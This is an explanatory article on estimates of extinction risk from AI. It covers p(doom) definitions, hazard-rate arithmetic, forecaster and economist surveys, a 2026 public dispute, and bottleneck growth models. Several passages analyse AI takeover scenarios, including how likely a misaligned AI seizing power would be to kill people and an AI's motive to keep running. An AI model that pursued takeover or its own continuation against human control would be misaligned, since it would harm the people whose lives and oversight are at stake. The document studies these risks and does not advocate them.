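# Economists' low estimates of AI extinction risk, and whether technological progress is a long-run existential threat

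## What do p(doom) and existential risk mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or do it some comparably bad and permanent harm. People who have thought hard about this risk give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, put the chance at 10% or higher. Many economists and technology optimists put it far lower. Their reasons are mostly economic and historical: big technologies tend to spread gradually, earlier ones did not end the world, investors do not seem to expect a catastrophe, and laws and markets already restrain much bad behaviour. The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic posted their worries online. An older question underlies the dispute: whether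 technological progress in general makes human extinction more or less likely over the centuries.

p(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's estimated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. It began as insider slang, and economists now use it too, as in the title of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

A car insurer can estimate the probability of an accident by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such estimates, classes them as subjective probabilities, meaning guesses that rest on the forecaster's judgment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, similarly describes anyone's estimate, presumably including his own, as a wild guess in Axios' *Here's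 how AI could kill us all* (2026). A p(doom) of 10% is therefore a report of how strongly somebody believes something, which isn't meaningless but is a different kind of number from an accident rate.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

The word "doom" causes at least as much confusion. Some people mean that every human dies. Others include the collapse of civilization, or a future in which people are alive but no longer in charge. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk", short for "existential risk", to mean only extinction. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a tiny informal survey, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count human disempowerment as doom, though many specialists do.

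Extinction simply means that no humans are left. In December 2022 the US Congress legally defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction (U.S. Code, 2022).

Philosophers generally use the word more broadly. Under the standard definition, which goes back to Nick Bostrom in 2002 and is restated in *Existential Risk*, an existential risk threatens either the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts the outcomes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and inescapable dystopia.

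The broader concept of existential catastrophe is useful because some futures with survivors look about as bad as extinction, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Extinction is also a slightly awkward benchmark. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe runs down, so the worry must be about dying out early. And if humans gave way to successors who were just as intelligent and just as capable of happiness, Greaves argues, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, though many humans would presumably take a more partial one.

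An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or humanity's permanent collapse or loss of control. This definition is hard to apply because people can't know early on whether a collapse or loss of control is permanent. A world dictatorship could look unshakeable in its first year and still fall forty years later.

A death toll is easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on a 2026 survey of experts and other forecasters, covers the risk of a global catastrophe, which it defines as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Today that means more than 800 million deaths. For comparison, the Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population.

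The three concepts overlap but are not neatly nested. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one.

One person can therefore honestly give three very different numbers. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI permanently takes power from humanity this century. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, guesses that literal extinction would follow in about 25% of such cases. The figure is well below 100% because keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an all-powerful AI could eventually reach, so even a slight motive to spare them might be enough. Extinction is still a substantial risk because the AI might lack that motive,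 or because killing people might help the takeover succeed.

If the forecaster accepts that 25% and sees no other route to extinction, their probability of extinction is 2.5%. Their probability of existential catastrophe is the full 10%, because permanent loss of control counts whether or not anyone dies. For global catastrophe, suppose they think a takeover would have a 60% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which gives 6%. If they also see a 9% chance of an AI-assisted war or pandemic that kills that many people but from which the world recovers, the total is 15%.

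So a person can truthfully answer 2.5%, 10% or 15% without changing their beliefs. A sceptic who says 2% and a worrier who says 10% may disagree much less than it seems if the sceptic means extinction and the worrier means loss of control.

The deadline matters too. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert's probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe, assuming rapid AI progress, was ten times as high for 2100 as for 2030. Deadlines are also easy to misstate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", and a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, although that decade runs to 2036.

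That survey answer is also conditional ("assuming rapid AI progress"). So are many other quoted figures, typically on somebody building AI far more capable than people, but the condition gets left out when people repeat them. Estimates also differ in which causes they count. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book that predicts near-certain extinction, gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, but that covers only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. It gives a separate estimate for people using AI to bring about the same result.

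### Risk per year

A probability with a deadline works well enough to describe one person's view of the risk over a century. For longer periods, it is easier to use the hazard rate, which is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

If the hazard rate is $h$ every year, the chance of surviving one year is $1-h$, and the chance of surviving $n$ years is $(1-h)^n$. With $h$ at 0.1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. With $h$ at 0.01%, it is about 90%.

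| Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% a year | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% a year | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An annual risk of extinction that looks negligible can make extinction nearly certain if the risk never goes away. At 0.1% a year, hardly anyone would notice the danger in a lifetime, but humanity would more likely than not be extinct within about 700 years. Cutting the annual risk tenfold, to 0.01%, would lengthen the average wait for extinction from 1,000 years to 10,000.

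The same arithmetic shows how much a deadline can hide. A 10% risk over ten years works out at about 1.05% a year. A 10% risk between now and 2100 works out at about 0.14% a year, roughly a seventh as much. (This spreads the danger evenly, which few people who worry about AI would do. They tend to expect most of it in the years around the arrival of very capable systems.)

If the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, humanity has no chance of surviving forever, but it does have a chance if the rate falls fast enough. For example, if the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 1% of its value each year, all the future risks add up to only about 10%, and humanity has about a 90% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Over very long periods, whether the hazard is rising or falling can matter more than its present level.

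Small risks from different causes roughly add up, so total existential risk includes the risk from AI as well as from nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. One technology can raise some of these risks and lower others. If AI's own dangers added 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk, but its help in stopping pandemics subtracted 0.08, the total would fall by 0.03 points.

### Misaligned AI and discontinuity

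A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment can be trivial or terrible, and the cases that matter for the extinction debate involve systems too capable for people to simply correct. Misuse is a separate danger, in which an AI does what its user intended, such as helping a terrorist design a virus.

A discontinuity is a jump in AI capability too fast for institutions to learn from smaller failures first. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash before the next generation of aircraft arrived, and a discontinuity would remove that chance to learn. Optimists and pessimists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey agreed that faster progress raises the risk by shortening the time to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

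### What economists mean by growth, productivity and expected utility

Growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services an economy produces, usually measured per person. Growth also compounds, so output doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year and in a little over seven years at 10%.

Productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of input, for example output per hour of work. People can also produce more by working longer, but the day has only so many hours. Over centuries, most of the rise in living standards has to come from better methods and machines, which is why economists who study long-run growth also study technology.

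Expected utility is a kind of expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Redwood Research puts the expected share of people who would die in an AI takeover at about half, based on a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance of outcomes in which about 35% die on average. In a simpler example from Gowers, if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

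An extra $1,000 means much more to a poor person than to a rich one, so economists usually average utility, a score for how good each outcome is for the person concerned, rather than money. An even bet between $80,000 and $20,000 gives someone who earns $40,000 an expected income of $50,000. But if halving their income would hurt exactly as much as doubling it would help, the bet would leave their expected utility unchanged, and a person who feels the loss more keenly will turn it down. Economists call this reluctance risk aversion, and it varies from person to person.

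The same method can weigh the benefits of AI against extinction. Score life without advanced AI at 100 and extinction at 0, and suppose that AI brings a 1% risk of extinction. Someone who scores life with AI at 105 gets an expected utility of 0.99 × 105, or about 104, and goes ahead. Someone who expects a smaller benefit, and scores life with AI at 100.5, gets about 99.5 and refuses. The two agree completely about the risk. (A person who also counts the generations who would never be born may find the gamble worse than either of these sums suggests.)

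### Three claims that people run together

People who are optimistic about AI often believe together that extinction by AI is unlikely, that the gains justify the risk, and that technology as a whole makes humanity safer. A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others.

Judging extinction by AI to be unlikely does not settle what anyone should do about it. Someone might put the risk at 0.5% and still find it intolerable, since a 0.5% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to more than 40 million expected deaths, and few people would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing. The same person might think that technology in general is making the world more dangerous, but worry mainly about engineered viruses and much less about AI.

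Whether the gains justify the risk depends on the probability of catastrophe, the size of the gains, how much risk aversion is reasonable, and whose lives count. A person with an incurable disease might accept a 10% chance of catastrophe for an AI that could find a cure, without believing that 10% is low. Other people may accept only a risk far below their own estimate. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, the median estimate of the chance of doom was 15%, and the median threshold for calling the risk unacceptable was 1%, though only a handful of people answered.

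The claim that technology makes humanity safer is about the total hazard rate from all causes, over a much longer period. Vaccines and asteroid-tracking telescopes lower that rate, while nuclear weapons raise it. Someone could believe that technology has lowered the total so far, and will keep doing so in most fields, and still regard AI as the terrible exception.

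## How low are economists' estimates of extinction from AI?

No published survey seems to report economists' forecasts of extinction from AI separately from everyone else's. The common claim that economists think the risk is far lower than AI safety researchers do therefore rests on statements by individual economists and on forecasts by groups that reason in a similar way.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI. The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 60 economists, 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. But the institute's highlights of the panel's 2026 risk forecasts give a single median for all the experts, without a breakdown by profession.

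A pooled median is weak evidence of what the economists in the pool think. If all 60 economists in wave 2 had answered a question with 0%, the overall median would have been the 79th lowest answer among the other 217 experts, which is only moderately below the middle of that group. The published figure might therefore look much the same whether the economists were extreme sceptics or had quite ordinary views.

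The limited indirect evidence suggests that economists' estimates are fairly typical. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared academic economists with AI company staff, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. Differences between the groups were small compared with disagreements within them. The Forecasting Research Institute had compared the professions in LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, and found only about as many statistically significant differences as chance would produce.

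Those comparisons were about AI progress and its economic effects, though, and someone with conventional views on growth can still have unusual views on extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of the economists raised existential risk unprompted when explaining their growth forecasts, but they treated it as an unlikely extreme.

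### Forecasts of a global catastrophe

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is the most recent large set of risk forecasts from a panel that includes economists. The panel's experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe and explained their answers in writing. They also gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

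The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 5% with no scenario specified, 2% if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These figures cover many disasters that most people would survive, so anyone who gives 5% to a global catastrophe should give a lower probability to sudden extinction.

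The same experts expect AI to do serious damage on a smaller scale. Their median probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62%, compared with 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Someone who gives a low probability of extinction can also still consider AI the biggest danger. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow.

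The most careful forecasts of extinction itself date from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, tried to persuade one another, and won prizes for good explanations. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the winner, so for the distant questions the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting the other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

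The tournament counted AI as causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of that by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million.

The median estimate for a global catastrophe from AI was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is crude, but it implies that they held fairly similar views about how often an AI catastrophe would cause extinction (18% of the time for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts). They disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe at all.

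Different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive explain only some of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

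The superforecasters are the closest measured proxy for sceptical economists. Arguments against extinction in the tournament included the extreme logistical difficulty of killing everyone, the likelihood that people would defend themselves, and how little an AI would gain by hunting down millions of people in remote places. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed similarly relied on historical base rates, slow adoption and policy responses when they forecast growth. But similar reasoning is weak evidence of what economists would say about extinction, and the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

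Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks. The experts did the same.

The table gives median probabilities of a global catastrophe caused by AI. All the forecasters used roughly the same definition of catastrophe. The last row comes from forecasts by four leading AI models on a dashboard the institute launched in September 2026.

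| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The tournament figures come from about 30 AI specialists, while LEAP combines AI specialists with economists and policy researchers. Because the groups differ, the second and third rows are not evidence that experts have grown calmer since 2022.

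Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of individual extinction forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after leaving out seven people who answered exactly 0%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most often quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. For one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is so far above the median because a minority gave very high answers.

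This 5% is hard to compare with the tournament's 3% because the researchers' question had no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment even if everybody lived. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that.

Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a lightly reworded version of the 2023 question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about extinction than most.

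AI researchers select themselves too, though less obviously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps people who learn about the field see dangers that outsiders miss, or perhaps people who already feared AI were more likely to learn about it. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, and the same problem affects any comparison between economists and safety researchers.

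The safety community also expects powerful AI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field answered a survey for a summit on existential security. Half of them gave dates between roughly 2032 and 2037 for an even chance of AI that can do the great majority of jobs. In the 2023 survey, the corresponding range for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. People who expect such systems within ten years will see more risk before any given date, even if they consider the systems no more dangerous than other people do.

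The most alarming recent survey figure depends partly on definitions. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts about catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. The experts put the likelihood of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if development continues on its current course, according to an Axios chart. MIT Sloan says these capabilities include self-improvement, autonomy and persuasion.

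LEAP's experts gave only a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. But the 272 experts were judging much smaller disasters, with a threshold such as one million deaths, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). LEAP's threshold is more than 800 times as high.

### What individual economists think

People usually associate scepticism about AI doom with economists such as Tyler Cowen, Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, who have argued against doom scenarios for years in blogs and debates. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, is a particularly useful case because he has given numerical estimates for defined events and has since changed them.

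In December 2025, Smith put the risk of total human extinction from AI at 0.1%. A couple of months later, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he now saw a risk of about 10% that AI would cause extinction or the collapse of civilization, chiefly because he had started to worry about people using AI agents to make a deadly virus. The 10% isn't directly comparable with the 0.1%, which covered only extinction. Smith said his earlier figure for collapse would have been perhaps 1%, which makes the rise tenfold.

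Smith gave no deadline, though he mentioned having a clearer idea of AI over the next twenty years or so. He also wouldn't estimate the chance that humanity would never recover from a collapse. When Shapira suggested 5% for a permanent catastrophe, Smith replied that he didn't have a good enough handle on it.

The way Smith arrived at 10% doesn't inspire much confidence in its precision. He questioned several AI models, which began at around 1.5%, and by his own account "badgered" them up to 10%. He had also noticed that the AI researchers' answers in 2023 bunched around 0% and 10%, and decided, at least partly out of caution, that it was better to act as if the second group was right.

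The models' agreement probably adds little evidence about the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 models from 33 developers, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Language models learn from what people write, including a great deal about p(doom), so their answers are not equivalent to 241 independent expert estimates.

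The economist Jakub Growiec, a co-author of *The Economics of p(doom)*, disagrees sharply with the sceptics. In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, he describes human extinction as the default outcome if AI development continues as usual. He argues on economic grounds that firms have overwhelming incentives to build ever more capable AI, and he thinks it very unlikely that the AI's goals will happen to suit long-run human flourishing. Because his claim is conditional, we can't infer from it how likely he thinks governments are to intervene or researchers are to solve the problem in time.

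Chad Jones, an economist who has written about AI's dangers, appears to have become more worried about timing. According to Smith's secondhand account of a private conversation, Jones used to expect the best and worst effects of AI to arrive together, and now expects the bad ones first. The account includes no numerical estimate.

In July 2026, more than 200 other prominent economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short public statement called *We Must Act Now*. They warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The one risk they named was large-scale job displacement, not extinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reports that Anton Korinek helped organise the statement and that Daron Acemoglu, a leading sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, signed it.

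Their silence about extinction doesn't show that they have a low p(doom). A statement that 200 people can sign will leave out whatever they disagree about, and many of these economists study labour markets. Economists can also doubt AI's productivity gains and still be concerned about its harms, as Acemoglu is.

| Economist | Date | Event | Estimate or view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Smith | December 2025 | Human extinction | 0.1% |
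| Noah Smith | Early 2026 | Extinction or collapse of civilization | About 10% |
| Jakub Growiec | 2024 | Extinction, if AI development continues under business as usual | The default outcome |
| Chad Jones (as Smith recounts) | Early 2026 | Serious harm from AI | Likely to come before the greatest benefits |
| Anton Korinek, Daron Acemoglu | July 2026 | Rapid economic upheaval, including job losses | Possible within ten years, and urgent |

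Two economists who both think about incentives can reach very different conclusions about the risk of extinction from AI. A typical economist may well give a lower estimate than a typical safety researcher, but saying that economists think the risk is tiny overstates the evidence.

### The September 2026 dispute

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a public post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

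Hubinger's estimate is far above what most forecasters expect. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, while Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance of a much worse event by about 2036.

Other specialists defended Hubinger. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Many people online instead saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or an advertisement for the power of Anthropic's products, weeks before a stock market flotation that could value the company at $2 trillion.

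As the argument spread, journalists and researchers cited older estimates, some of which had changed as they were repeated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10% to 20% in news reports and about 50% in *The Economics of p(doom)*. These discrepancies make lists of famous people's p(doom) an unreliable basis for comparing professions.

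Economists' outlets mostly responded by turning to other topics. On 25 September, Duncan Weldon discussed the controversy in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), published by a University of Chicago centre that regularly polls leading economists. Weldon left open whether to take extinction seriously, and moved on to the risk that investors were paying too much for AI companies. The largest data-centre builders were set to invest around $800 billion in 2026, enough that a slump in AI could hurt the whole economy.

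In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) answers the question of whether robots will kill everyone with "Hard to say." He worries that AI companies' warnings draw attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and he doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulation. He is more sympathetic to forecasts of smaller AI disasters, because people can check them and perhaps learn something about the larger ones.

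Both writers doubted that the probability of extinction was the most useful thing to discuss, but neither gave a low estimate of it. A fairly worried person could share their doubt.

AI researchers, meanwhile, seem to want more caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That doesn't necessarily mean they have high p(doom)s, since some may tolerate less risk.

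## Why do economists expect gradual change, and what if AI progress speeds up suddenly?

Economists who doubt that AI will transform the world quickly usually think of production as limited by bottlenecks. Making almost anything takes many different tasks, and a task that remains slow or scarce limits total output however productive AI makes the others. A builder who gets perfect drawings in a second, for example, still has to pour the concrete.

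### How bottlenecks limit growth

The standard version of this idea is a model that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones published in 2019, which Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, sets out step by step. Each task $i$ yields an amount $y_i$. People do the task until somebody automates it, and machines or software do it from then on. The amounts combine into total output $Y$:

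$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The important number is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of a single task makes total output infinite. If it is below 1, every task is essential and the scarce ones limit total output.

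With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the formula works like average speed on a car journey. Suppose a driver covers two equal stretches of road at the same speed, and then the first stretch becomes instantaneous. The trip takes half as long, so the average speed doubles, and no further improvement to the first stretch can help. Likewise, if half of all tasks required no resources, output would only double.

That calculation assumes the same people and machines stay on the other half of the tasks. If the workers whose tasks were automated all move to the remaining ones, output quadruples in the simplest version of the model. That would still be an enormous change, adding about 7 percentage points to annual growth if spread over twenty years. So bottlenecks limit the total gain from automating a given set of tasks, but how quickly that gain arrives depends on how fast the automation happens.

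Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, the total value of what the country produces, and work that a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for very roughly a third. The table shows how much GDP would rise if AI became infinitely productive at each, with everything else unchanged.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
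|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 14% | 50% | 238% |

The answer for cognitive work depends heavily on $\sigma$, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. One reason to think the true value is below 1 is that information technology still earns only 2% to 3% of US GDP, as Jones shows, even though computing has become extremely cheap. If tasks could easily replace one another, businesses would have shifted far more of their activity to the ones that computers do well.

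The most sceptical estimate from this family of models is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 calculation, recounted by Karger and colleagues, that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He reasoned that most of the tasks AI could affect were either of low value or too hard to automate reliably. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got about 0.7 points. Both estimates covered the following decade and were based on what AI could do in the GPT-4 era, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

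### Steady growth through electricity and computing

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, but none changed the trend for long. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone who had known in 1970 that this increase was coming would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth, and probably not many would have.

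The 2019 model offers an explanation, because in it automation at a steady rate gives steady growth, and growth accelerates only if the rate of automation does. Suppose people automate 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. Workers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, doing more of each, and output per person grows at $0.01/(1-0.5)$, or 2% a year. Jones admits that this result strictly holds only once machines do almost everything, so it may not describe the present economy. A gloomier reading is that growth would have slowed without electricity and computers, and AI may just be the next invention that keeps it at 2%.

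Adoption takes time as well. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. Companies have to reorganise around a new technology before they benefit from it, and power plants take time to build.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures for AI. In the slow one, machines keep improving faster than people by about 3.6 percentage points a year, the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business since 1950. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. In the fast one, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

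Economists and AI optimists disagree mainly about how long such tasks will last. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks stay human forever and $\sigma$ is 0.3, automating the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to these weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

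The slow simulation also has a weaker basis in history than it seems to. Nobody has good records of which tasks machines were doing in 1957, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, their minimum estimate of the gap for private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The general point about bottlenecks still holds, but the forecast for 2075 doesn't deserve much confidence.

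### What economists forecast in early 2026

Most economists' own forecasts look more like the slow simulation. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions. They first forecast US growth based on everything they believed about AI, then forecast it again under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios were much like LEAP's, and in the rapid one AI compresses years of research into months or even days.

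The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth. "AI experts" combines the company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

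The paper's abstract roughly summarizes all the experts' forecasts as growth of "around 4%" under rapid progress, but the economists' own forecast is 3.5%. Even 3.5% growth would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than 2.5% growth would. And 2.5% is slightly higher than most government and private forecasts for the late 2020s, which are close to 2%.

On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress, which includes automating almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days, and a 14% chance to rapid progress. But they doubted that such abilities would quickly lead to economic growth. Their most common reason was slow adoption, but they also cited shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among the experts came from different beliefs about what very capable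 AI would do to the economy, and much less from beliefs about how capable AI would become.

The forecasts behind these medians were very uncertain. For 2045–49 under rapid progress, the median economist's 80% range ran from 1% to 7% a year. The sample also has weaknesses. About 3% of the 4,866 experts of all kinds who were contacted finished the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited for being well known, such as Nobel laureates. The survey also closed before most of the 2026 evidence about automated AI research appeared.

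### Does modest growth mean a low risk of extinction?

A forecast of modest growth supports a low estimate of extinction risk only with several further assumptions. If bottlenecks keep economic change gradual, people will continue to do essential work for decades. AI systems will depend on them to run power stations, repair cables and make chips, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. Meanwhile, companies and governments will learn from smaller accidents and tighten the rules. Extinction would require an AI to become self-sufficient without people reacting, which seems unlikely if becoming self-sufficient takes fifty years.

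This argument has some merit, because an AI that wants to keep running has a strong reason not to kill the people who maintain its data centres, at least until robots can do the job. But dependence on people doesn't protect us from a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, or from an AI that recklessly pursues some goal without planning for its own survival.

More importantly, GDP is a poor measure of danger. In the bottleneck model with $\sigma$ at 0.5, AI that became infinitely good at software would cause a one-off rise in GDP of about 2%, which would be easy to miss among ordinary booms and recessions. The same AI could presumably break into almost any computer system. Virology is also a tiny part of the economy, so a dangerous advance there might barely raise GDP either. The economists in the survey forecast growth of 3.5% for a world in which AI can do years of research in days, so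 they see modest growth as compatible with extremely powerful AI.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that bottlenecks, or weak links, delay AI's benefits but "may actually speed up the risks", because an attacker needs to break only one link of a chain. For example, suppose $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 and a tenth of all tasks depend on some computer network. Making those tasks infinitely productive would raise total output by 11%. An attack that cut the output of those tasks by 90% would reduce total output by 47%, at least until people worked around the damage.

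Losing half of GDP would be a disaster and might kill many people, but it would be far less severe than human extinction. Jones's argument is better at showing that AI could do terrible harm in a slowly growing economy than that it could kill everyone.

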